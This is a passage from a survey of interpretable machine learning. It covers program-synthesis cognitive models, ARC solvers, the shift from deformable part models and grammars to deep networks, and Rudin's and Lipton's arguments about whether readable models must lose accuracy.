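AlphaEvolve can also model the behaviour of AI systems. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models at rock-paper-scissors, against computer opponents with exploitable habits. The strongest language models won more often than people. The program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices tracked its opponent in a more sophisticated way than the program fitted to people's choices. However, a program that predicts a language model's moves need not resemble the computation inside the model.

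A readable program can also fit the data in an invalid way, such as by using the choice it is supposed to predict. DisCo, the system in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026), guards against this. It scrambles the later part of a person's data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. Without such checks, the search tended to produce programs that broke the rules of the task.

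DisCo's scores combine fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, and lower is better. These are its best averages over five runs:

| Task | Best standard model | DisCo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 |

For planning, the search did best when it started from an existing psychological model. For learning and memory, it did better without one.

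### Programs for ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe SOAR, which uses a language model to generate 3,000 Python programs per puzzle. It runs them on the examples, then gives the model the faulty outputs of promising programs and samples 3,000 revisions. SOAR also retrains the model on its own attempts. Even failed programs are useful for this, because each correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the grids it produced.

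This search raised the models' scores from 1–2 per cent to 14–26 per cent, depending on the model. Retraining added another 10 to 19 points, and practice on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3 to 5. In mid-2025, SOAR's best score on the 400 public test puzzles of the first version of ARC was 52 per cent. Language models have improved greatly since then.

SOAR chooses its answer by a vote among all 6,000 programs, giving more weight to those that got more of the examples right. A person can read any program that produced the winning grid, but those programs may have used different rules to produce it.

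In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used programs to explain people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They gave a language model the program for the correct rule and one person's wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines of the program. They then ran each edited program and kept those that reproduced the grid exactly. With 15 edited programs per grid, this method explained 49 per cent of the wrong attempts. On the training puzzles, it explained about twice as many as an exhaustive search through 16 million single-line edits.

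On these training puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than those for correct answers. The editing method is biased towards shorter programs, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened the programs by only 5 per cent. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections to find the one that fits. A program that matched a common wrong answer always used the same reflection, which made 14 lines of code unnecessary. These results suggest that people often settle for a simpler rule, but they do not establish which rule any one person used, because the method typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid.

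### World models written as code

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so an AI agent can try out plans before acting. Many world models are neural networks, but language models can now write them as programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that the language model only writes the code. Running the code produces the predictions, so people can reproduce and check them.

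In *One Life to Learn* (2025), the program is a collection of laws, each with a condition and an effect. For example, one law might be that a zombie near the player moves towards the player. The learner adjusts the parameters that combine the laws until the combination best explains its observations. The combined laws then give probabilities for events such as the zombie's next move. The system in *Schema* (2026) leaves its language model's weights unchanged. It stores what it learns about the environment as revisions to a program, and a person can inspect every revision.

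Readable code can make errors easier to find. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes tests with a simulated two-joint arm. The joint angles determine the fingertip's position, but all the earlier code-writing methods in the comparison moved the fingertip as if it were a free point. A reader can spot this mistake in the code, whereas a neural network could make the same mistake without it being visible in any single weight.

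In VisualPatchWorld's own method, a language model proposes the form of each law and numerical optimisation estimates the constants. This method raised the score from 88.5 to 98.9 per cent on the arm task, and from 12.8 to 92.3 per cent on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block.

The most accurate program is sometimes organised in a way a reader might not expect. *OPINE-World* (2026) learns programs for ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC made of interactive games. Most of its programs keep the main rules of the game together and use small helper functions for the objects. When the researchers made the language model organise the code by type of object, the code was longer and predicted less accurately. Many events in these games involve several objects, so their rules do not belong to any one type.

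## Why deep networks took over

Neural networks replaced structured learners in most of the vision and language tasks where structured learners had been used, and many recent program learners use a neural network as an aid. The replacement is easiest to study in object detection, because researchers tested both kinds of system on the same PASCAL VOC photographs.

### R-CNN against part models

Scores on PASCAL VOC rose only slowly between 2010 and 2012. Ross Girshick, one of the developers of the deformable part model, then helped to build a detector with no explicit parts, called R-CNN. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe how it works:

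1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A convolutional network turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. For each class, a simple classifier weighs these numbers and gives the region a score.

An optional last step adjusts the edges of the boxes. By 2014, the average precision scores were:

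| Detector | VOC 2007 | VOC 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7 | 33.4 |
| Part model combined with image segmentation | not given | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| R-CNN with adjusted boxes | 58.5 | 53.7 |

Song and colleagues' And-Or detector had scored 34.7 and 29.4. (The part model scores higher on VOC 2010 here than in their comparison, probably because this version also uses the context of each box.)

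R-CNN learned from more data than the part models did. Its network first trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, whose labels name an object without locating it. It then trained further on the much smaller PASCAL set, a step called fine-tuning. The part models trained only on the PASCAL photographs.

### Part models with learned features

R-CNN replaced the hand-designed HOG features with learned ones, and it also dropped the parts. In 2014 several groups separated these two changes by giving a part model the network's features. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, took their features from the network's fifth layer, without fine-tuning. Combining their scores with those of R-CNN gives a series of steps from one detector to the other on VOC 2007:

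| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Part model with HOG features | 33.7 |
| Replace HOG with the network's fifth-layer features | 44.4 |
| Replace the part model with R-CNN, using nearly the same features | 44.2 |
| Fine-tune the network | 47.3 |
| Add the network's last two layers | 54.2 |

About half of the 20.5-point gap came from putting better features into a part model. The rest came from fine-tuning and the last two layers, and dropping the parts contributed nothing. The shares depend on the order in which the changes are made, since the last two layers add only half a point without fine-tuning.

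Parts did become much less useful once the features improved. Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2014), in *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model ...*, found the same pattern with their own part model:

| Study | Features | Without parts | With parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girshick and colleagues | HOG | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Girshick and colleagues | Network | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| Wan and colleagues | HOG | 22.8 | 30.7 |
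| Wan and colleagues | Network | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Wan and colleagues | Network, trained together with the detector | 43.1 | 46.5 |

A likely reason is that the network had already learned something like parts. Some units in its fifth layer respond to cat heads, others to human faces or to the upper left quarter of a circle. When Girshick and colleagues let these responses shift by one cell and left out explicit parts, the score rose to 45.2, slightly higher than with eight parts per view.

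Savalle, Tsogkas and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models with CNN Features*, used network features to raise a part model's score by 14.5 points, but it still scored 3.9 points below R-CNN with features from the same layer. They suspected that two assumptions in the part model's explicit structure reduced its accuracy. The model sorts the training objects into three groups by the proportions of their boxes, so each template learns from only about a third of the data. It also allows only three box shapes, whereas R-CNN reshapes every region to the same square.

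### A part model written as a network

Girshick and colleagues also showed that a deformable part model can be rewritten as a convolutional network that computes the same scores. Each step of the part model's search becomes a layer:

1. A convolution slides every template across the grid of features and records how well it matches at each position.
2. A pooling layer lets each part move, at a cost.
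3. A second convolution adds the score of the whole object to the scores of its parts, each taken from the part's usual position. Its weights are all 0, except for a single 1 for the whole and for each part.
4. A final layer takes the maximum over the different views of the object.

The pooling layer replaces the score f(p) at each position p with

D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)]

where d is the cost of moving from p to q. Suppose a part scores 2, 0 and 5 at three neighbouring positions, and moving it one cell costs 1. At the middle position, it scores 0 if it stays, 2 − 1 = 1 if it moves left and 5 − 1 = 4 if it moves right, so the layer outputs 4. Ordinary max pooling, a standard layer in convolutional networks, would output 5. It is the special case in which movement is free within a fixed window and impossible beyond it.

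The third step is the part model's And-node, and the fourth is its Or-node. Wan and colleagues call the same steps in their network AND-like and OR-like.

The two kinds of detector therefore differ less in form than in how much their designers fix in advance. The designers of the part model chose the HOG features and the zeros and ones in the third step, but a network could learn both. The conversion also works for larger object grammars if a program can find the best parse exactly in a fixed number of steps. It does not work when the links between parts form loops, as the sideways links in an And-Or graph often do, because the search must then repeat until its answer stops changing.

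### Features fixed by hand

There is strong evidence that hand-designed features held structured learners back. Replacing HOG was the largest single step between the part model and R-CNN. An earlier experiment by Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick, in which people took over individual stages of a part-based detector, also supports this. Wan and colleagues report that the detector improved significantly when people detected the parts or removed duplicate boxes.

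However, learning the features was not enough by itself. Two earlier methods learned features for part models without a deep network and gained only 2.5 and 4 points over their own HOG versions. The network's depth and its training on ImageNet probably mattered too.

The terminal nodes of image grammars had the same weakness. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Structured Generative Models*, argue that line segments, rectangles and small patches limited earlier And-Or graphs. Their And-Or graph only arranges whole objects in a scene, while one neural network detects the objects in a picture and another turns a planned layout into a realistic image.

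Better model structure could also help a great deal, even with the same features, if someone supplied the right parts. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) kept the HOG features and changed only the structure of a face detector. Rigid templates reached an average precision of 76 with 900 training faces. A part model that had to find its own parts reached 79, and one trained on hand-marked parts reached 91 with fewer than 200 faces.

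### Search without gradients

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights at once. Learning a grammar means choosing whether to add a rule, a part or an alternative. A rule can't be added in small fractions, so the learning program has to try out candidates, as Tu and colleagues' program did with its fragments.

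Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that gradients helped. Their part model scored 40.8 with fixed network features, 43.3 when they trained it on the boxes left after removing duplicates, and 46.5 when this training also adjusted the network's features. HOG has no weights to adjust, so they could not train the features in the HOG version.

But the same experiment shows that discrete choices don't always prevent gradient descent. A part's position is a choice among alternatives, and training adjusts the weights for the chosen position. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) also describes a detector that learns its parts this way, without anyone marking them.

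Choosing the structure itself, such as how many parts to use or which rules to include, is harder. Networks largely avoided this problem because people chose the number and type of layers before training. None of these experiments trained the same grammar both by search and by gradient descent, so the evidence that discrete search held grammars back is indirect.

### More data and faster hardware

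Zhu and colleagues tested whether more training data would improve the older detectors. For 11 classes, they expanded the PASCAL training set from 6,167 objects to 81,075. Some detectors got worse with more examples until the researchers readjusted a setting that controls overfitting. Even then, rigid templates improved little beyond about ten templates per class with 100 examples each. Extending the steepest curve, for motorbikes, suggested that a score of 95 would take a trillion examples.

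Part models did better with the same features, scoring 63 on buses against 56 for rigid templates, but they also levelled off. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari trained a part model on up to 25,774 cars. Training on all of them improved the result by only 1 per cent over training on a third. Increasing the number of templates from 4 to 16 helped, but the detector did worse with 30 than with 4.

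R-CNN made better use of extra examples. In a test with 200 classes, adding up to 1,000 examples per class to the fine-tuning data raised its score from 26.5 to 29.7. It could also learn from photographs collected for a different task, because all the classes share one network. In an ordinary part model, each class has its own templates, so pictures of dogs don't improve the templates for sofas.

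More computation also helped. Replacing R-CNN's network with a 16-layer one raised its VOC 2007 score from 58.5 to 66.0, but the new network took about seven times as long to run. Graphics processors made this practical. R-CNN with its original network took 13 seconds per image to propose regions and compute their features on a graphics processor, compared with 53 seconds on an ordinary processor.

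The evidence for this cause is good but incomplete, because none of these studies trained a HOG part model on nearly as many photographs as R-CNN's network had. The results for cars and motorbikes suggest that a part model would have gained little from the extra photographs. Zhu and colleagues concluded that object detection needed "better models" to make use of big data. They were right that more data alone would not be enough, but the model that succeeded was a deep network rather than one of the richer part models they had tested.

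### A new design for every problem

A structured learner's design, such as BPL's pen model, often suits only one kind of data. R-CNN transferred more easily. With the same settings, it scored 31.4 on the 200-class test, ahead of the previous best of 24.3. With small changes, it could also label the separate regions of an image.

Because of this advantage, an improvement made for one problem can quickly benefit many others, so research effort accumulates. The clearest example comes from language, where researchers parsed sentences with a network designed for translation. The advantage need not make a system more accurate on any one task.

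### From grammars to language models

A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "the dog barked", "the dog" is a noun phrase and "barked" is a verb phrase. For decades, the leading parsers used stochastic grammars. The standard test compares a parser's output with hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The F1 score combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds.

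Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, treated parsing as a translation problem. Their network reads a sentence and writes out its tree as a string of labels and brackets, with XX in place of each word:

```
the dog barked  →  (S (NP XX XX )NP (VP XX )VP )S
```

The network contains no rules of grammar, and nothing forces it to close every bracket. The version trained on the most data produced badly formed trees for 14 of 1,700 sentences. The researchers repaired these trees by adding brackets at one end.

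| Parser | Training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley parser, based on a grammar | 40,000 sentences parsed by hand | 90.4 |
| Network without attention | The same | Below 70 |
| Network with attention | The same | 88.3 |
| Five networks with attention, combined | The same | 90.5 |
| Best earlier combination of grammar-based parsers | The same, plus text parsed by machine | 92.4 |
| Network with attention | About 11 million sentences, nearly all parsed by machine | 92.5 |

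On the same small dataset, the grammar beat a single network by about two points. The network scored higher only when it was trained on 11 million sentences labeled by older parsers. Vinyals and colleagues ran two existing parsers, including the Berkeley parser, on news text and kept the sentences that both parsed the same way.

The network's developers doubted that a standard parser could easily train on as much text as their network did. Grammar-based parsers slow down sharply as sentences get longer, whereas the network handled more than 120 sentences per second on an ordinary processor. This supports the explanation that deep networks took over because of data and hardware.

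On other kinds of text, the network lost its lead and scored slightly below the best version of the Berkeley parser. It scored 95.7 against 96.2 on a set of questions and 84.6 against 84.8 on web pages.

Later networks narrowed the role of grammars further. Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, built a neural parser that scored 92.08 and found that it had learned much of the information that grammars and detailed dictionaries used to provide. Nobody had to write this information down, but it also couldn't be read off the network's weights.

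Large language models learn by predicting the next word, and they can translate a text or answer a question without first producing a parse tree. Russin (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, reviews evidence that they write complex grammatical sentences, reason in several steps and produce original computer programs. Many researchers had thought that such abilities required compositional processing, in which a system builds complex meanings by combining simpler ones. Russin suggests that training on large amounts of text may teach a network to learn compositionally, even if its designers didn't build in that ability.

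### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from cases like these that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research, "and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones.

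One of Sutton's examples is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The detection and parsing results fit the same pattern. R-CNN improved with a larger network, and the neural parser outperformed the grammars when trained on millions of sentences.

The economist Brad DeLong accepts that this approach keeps winning, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025) he asks on what range of problems it wins. Data can be scarce even when computation is plentiful. On Omniglot, BPL kept a large lead over most networks when both had only five background alphabets to learn from. On tabular data, deep networks never displaced other methods as completely as in vision.

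Human design also continued to matter within deep networks. Adding attention raised the neural parser's score from below 70 to 88.3 without extra data. Convolution builds in the human assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. These ideas are much more general than a list of the parts of a clock, so they do not contradict Sutton, but they make it harder to separate general methods from human knowledge.

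Readable models could still succeed even if Sutton is right. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the main ways to exploit computation, and a computer can search for rules and programs as well as for chess moves. CORELS and FunSearch do this, and a person can read the results. Sutton's argument counts against structured learners that depend on handmade features, relations or drawing rules, as many did.

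### And-Or graphs inside a network

Some researchers kept the grammar but used it to design deep networks. Xi Song and Tianfu Wu, who had worked on the And-Or detector, later helped design AOGNets, a family of deep networks in which an And-Or graph determines how the pieces connect (Li, Song and Wu, 2017).

Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, which are grids that record where different features appear. An AOGNet divides these channels into groups and treats the groups as the words of a sentence. With two groups, one terminal node processes both groups together, and two others process one group each. An And-node places the results of those two side by side, and an Or-node adds the And-node's output to that of the first terminal node. With four groups, there are ten possible stretches of neighbouring groups, and the complete graph has ten nodes of each type.

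On ImageNet, the top-1 error is the percentage of images for which a network's first answer is wrong:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 23.0% |
| DPN-98 | 61.6 | 20.15% |
| Small AOGNet | 11.9 | 22.28% |
| Medium AOGNet | 40.3 | 19.82% |
| Large AOGNet | 60.7 | 19.34% |

The small AOGNet beat ResNet-152, a standard deep network, with a fifth as many weights. Li and colleagues credit the grammar, because both networks use the same basic operation at each node. However, in their separate test of resistance to misleading images, another version of ResNet-152 had an error rate of 21.7 per cent on ordinary images, slightly lower than the small AOGNet's. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the small AOGNet's advantage, but the medium and large AOGNets had lower error rates than both versions of ResNet-152.

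The grammar in an AOGNet no longer describes objects. Its "words" are groups of channels instead of object parts such as wheels or windows. Its Or-nodes add up all the alternatives without choosing one, so the network produces no parse graph that could explain its answer.

Li and colleagues report that AOGNet had the best interpretability score among the networks they compared. The score counts the different detectors for recognisable concepts in the last convolutional layer, but does not test whether a person can follow the network's reasoning. A person can read the grammar that connects an AOGNet's layers, but the same grammar would work equally well for recognising cats or lorries.

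## Whether readable models must be less accurate

Deep networks recognise photographs far more accurately than grammars and rules do, and DARPA's notional chart implied a similar trade-off for machine learning in general. On tabular data with named features, the evidence from rule lists was mixed. The single list in the stroke study came within 0.02 AUC of a random forest, and the three rules for predicting reoffending in Florida did as well as every rival method.

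A precise version of the trade-off claim has to name the data, the rival and a limit on the readable model's size. Let k be the largest number of rules, leaves or terms that a reader will accept. Then, with both errors measured on new cases,

cost of readability = error of the best readable model with at most k parts − error of the rival

Comparing the accuracy of readable and complicated models means little without a limit on the readable model's size, because a tree with a million leaves can imitate almost any model, but nobody could read it. A readable model can also be more accurate than a complicated one, because the complicated one may have fitted chance patterns in its training data.

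### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, but limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features. On such data, after preprocessing, logistic regression and rule lists often perform about as well as deep networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together). Rudin had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

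One of these projects predicted failures in New York City's power grid using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Simple models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure this benefit, which requires experts with time to revise the data. Rudin also accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computation to build.

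In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead entered an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to the score. The model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

Rudin also argues that even correct post-hoc explanations can leave out important information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For one picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not why those parts favour a dog over a flute.

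Another objection to COMPAS is that a judge who cannot see its formula may not know that it leaves out how serious the current crime is. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If a clerk has a 1 per cent chance of entering each of 130 COMPAS answers wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With only the three facts in the CORELS list to enter, about 3 per cent would.

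Rudin suggests a possible law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Either law would work only if someone seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

### Many good models

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. For a class of models F, it is

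R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. The model f̂ has the lowest loss in the class F, and θ is the tolerance. If f̂ gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 21 per cent wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

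*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) explains why a large set of good models makes a simple, accurate model more likely. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good and the simple ones are scattered among them at random, 526 simple models are enough for a 99 per cent chance that the best of them will do nearly as well as the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the number needed rises to 5,156.

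Semenova and colleagues point out that simple models are not a random sample in practice. The argument is more realistic if we assume instead that every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, and that models close together have similar losses. A larger Rashomon set can then contain more simple models.

The first assumption is reasonable when few features matter. If a risk rises steadily with age from 5 to 45 per cent, a rule list with five age bands can match it to within 4 percentage points. But if ten features interact in complicated ways, dividing each into five bands would produce almost 10 million combinations, and a short list may not be able to approximate the true pattern closely.

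### Why noise helps simple models

Outcomes are noisy when cases with identical features can turn out differently. Two patients may have the same medical record, but only one has a stroke. Noise brings the error rates of good and mediocre models closer together. If a model's error rate is e without noise, and chance then reverses each outcome with probability ρ, the new error rate is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

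Suppose that a complicated model is perfect without noise and a short rule list gets 6 per cent of cases wrong:

| Outcomes reversed | Errors of complicated model | Errors of short list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 6 points |
| 10% | 10% | 14.8% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 30% | 32.4% | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 40% | 41.2% | 1.2 points |

With a tolerance of 3 points, the short list is outside the Rashomon set at 10 per cent noise and inside it at 30 per cent. This calculation favours the complicated model because it assumes that the complicated model has already learned the true pattern. In practice, that model has to learn from the noisy outcomes and may memorise some of the noise.

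Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads people to simpler models:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case.
2. The model's results on the training data therefore become a worse guide to its results on new data.
3. An analyst notices the difference when testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
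4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are good, so an even simpler one may do just as well.

The researchers tested the third step by adding noise to four datasets. As the noise increased, the best depth for a decision tree fell. For the fourth step, they found in 19 datasets that the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more features. When they reversed up to 25 per cent of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

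These results do not establish the claim about black boxes, because models in a Rashomon set are compared only with the best model in their own class. Thousands of shallow trees may be nearly as accurate as the best shallow tree while a boosted model is more accurate than all of them. Noise makes such a lead smaller, but its size still has to be measured.

### Finding the best small tree

A greedy learner, which chooses one test at a time, may miss an accurate small model even when one exists. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. A small decision tree that tests both valves is always right. But if all four combinations are equally common, neither valve predicts failure on its own, so a greedy learner may start by testing something irrelevant.

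Algorithms that learn optimal sparse decision trees avoid the mistakes of greedy splitting by scoring the whole tree. They use the CORELS objective, but with a penalty for each leaf instead of each rule, and a search with bounds like those in CORELS can find the best tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a faster compromise that searches all combinations of questions near the top of the tree and chooses greedily further down, where this does less harm.

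These methods bear on an older dispute about whether accuracy requires complex models. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent the greedy tree learner CART, argued in 2001 that it usually does, and gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, now FICO, replied that a credit scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) sides with Hoadley and objects that Breiman had graded CART, not decision trees in general. Rudin sees "a world of difference" between a CART tree and an optimised one.

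*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly. The other methods, including optimal sparse trees, greedy trees and logistic regression, had no clear order, though an optimal tree may still be smaller than a greedy one of the same accuracy. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so its results cannot settle whether readable models must be less accurate than black boxes.

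### Against boosted trees and pretrained networks

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, does include black boxes. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, with a random forest at its default settings fixed at 1,000. A method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss. The ratings below come from the autumn 2026 leaderboard, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *TabAbax*. The last column gives the share of a method's error that switching to the best method on each dataset would remove, on average.

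| Method | Elo | Removable error |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained network | 1,859 | 8% |
| RealMLP, a deep network trained on each dataset | 1,406 | 16% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% |

All the methods except TabPFN-3.5 had their settings tuned for each dataset. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many other tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

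The explainable boosting machine is the most accurate of the widely used readable models here. It adds up one curve for each feature and usually some terms for pairs of features, all of which a person can plot. It beat the random forest, but its rating implies it would beat XGBoost on only about a third of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 on about one in forty.

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it exaggerates small differences. The last column suggests that XGBoost's error was typically about 4 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and TabPFN-3.5's about 15 per cent lower. An error of 0.20 would fall to about 0.19 with XGBoost and 0.17 with TabPFN-3.5. A hospital might give up XGBoost's small gain in accuracy to have a model it can check, but hesitate to give up TabPFN-3.5's larger one.

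These results count against the broadest form of Rudin's position. The 2018 essay includes logistic regression among the simple models that performed about as well as black boxes. On TabArena, the linear model would beat XGBoost on only about a tenth of datasets, although nobody revised the data by hand as Rudin recommends. The 2025 essay describes linear models as too simple for many problems and relies on additive models and optimised trees. It also states that neural networks cannot make real progress on many noisy problems, but the tabular foundation models that now lead TabArena are neural networks.

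The advantage of tabular foundation models over boosted trees is usually modest, and it doesn't appear on every dataset. *TabTune* (2025) reports an advantage of roughly 1.5 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. On 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records, 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

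The leaderboard has no rule lists or single trees, and an explainable boosting machine for a table with 100 features has at least 100 curves. A model that fits on an index card therefore probably loses more accuracy than these figures show, except on data as noisy as the Florida records.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a foundation model easier to inspect by changing its last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. The modified model performed as well as other foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction, but a network that nobody can read still determines which patients are similar.

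### When the features have no names

Named features do not guarantee a short rule either. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of 20 switches are up. There is no noise and every feature has a clear meaning, but a tree needs 1,048,576 leaves to predict the light perfectly, and any tree that leaves out a switch does no better than guessing. An additive model fails too, because no switch has an effect of its own. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models generally lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together. A one-line program that counts the switches that are up can predict the light perfectly, so whether a short readable model exists also depends on the language available to the learner.

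Readable models are usually harder to make accurate for images, sound and text. A second of recorded speech may contain 16,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Words do have meanings, but a rule that counts "good" as praise will misclassify "not as good as the first one". The noise argument does not help much here because, as Rudin observes, a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complicated model can keep improving beyond the point where noise would limit it in other problems. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language.

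For images, Rudin therefore proposes a different kind of interpretable model. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others added a layer to a deep network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the original networks. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. However, it learns its own measure of similarity, and a person who sees two matched throats cannot tell whether the network responded to their colour, their texture or the background.

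Looking back on the programme in 2021, DARPA's managers also reported some evidence against a fixed trade-off. Training a system to explain itself had sometimes improved its performance, they said, perhaps because the explanations gave it extra information to learn from. They did not expect this in every case. Such systems can still be deep networks, so the finding does not show that a rule list or a grammar could perform as well as a deep network.

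## Whether people understand these models better

A model can be readable and accurate but still hard to follow. Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He argued that linear models, rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

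A model can be long as a whole but quick to apply. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can contain 1,023 different questions. Nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but following one case through it takes only ten steps. The small network that distinguishes a T from an L needs 750 multiplications per image. A patient person could do these by hand and get the network's answer without learning what makes the network classify an image as a T.

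Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. Parts with an intuitive meaning can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Billa and colleagues still used Lipton's categories in 2026, and limited the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can follow the resulting trees.

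Such experiments can measure at least three abilities:

- **Simulation:** working out the model's answer with the model in view.
- **Prediction:** anticipating what the system will do in a new case, without an explanation to consult.
- **Error detection:** noticing when the model's answer is wrong.

Trust is different from all three. As Lipton points out, it can mean confidence that a model is accurate, comfort with the model, or willingness to give it control. A person may trust a model whose answers they cannot predict, or correctly predict that a model will fail.

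### Tables, trees and rules

A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory surveyed papers on explainable AI and found that many methods had never been tested on people.

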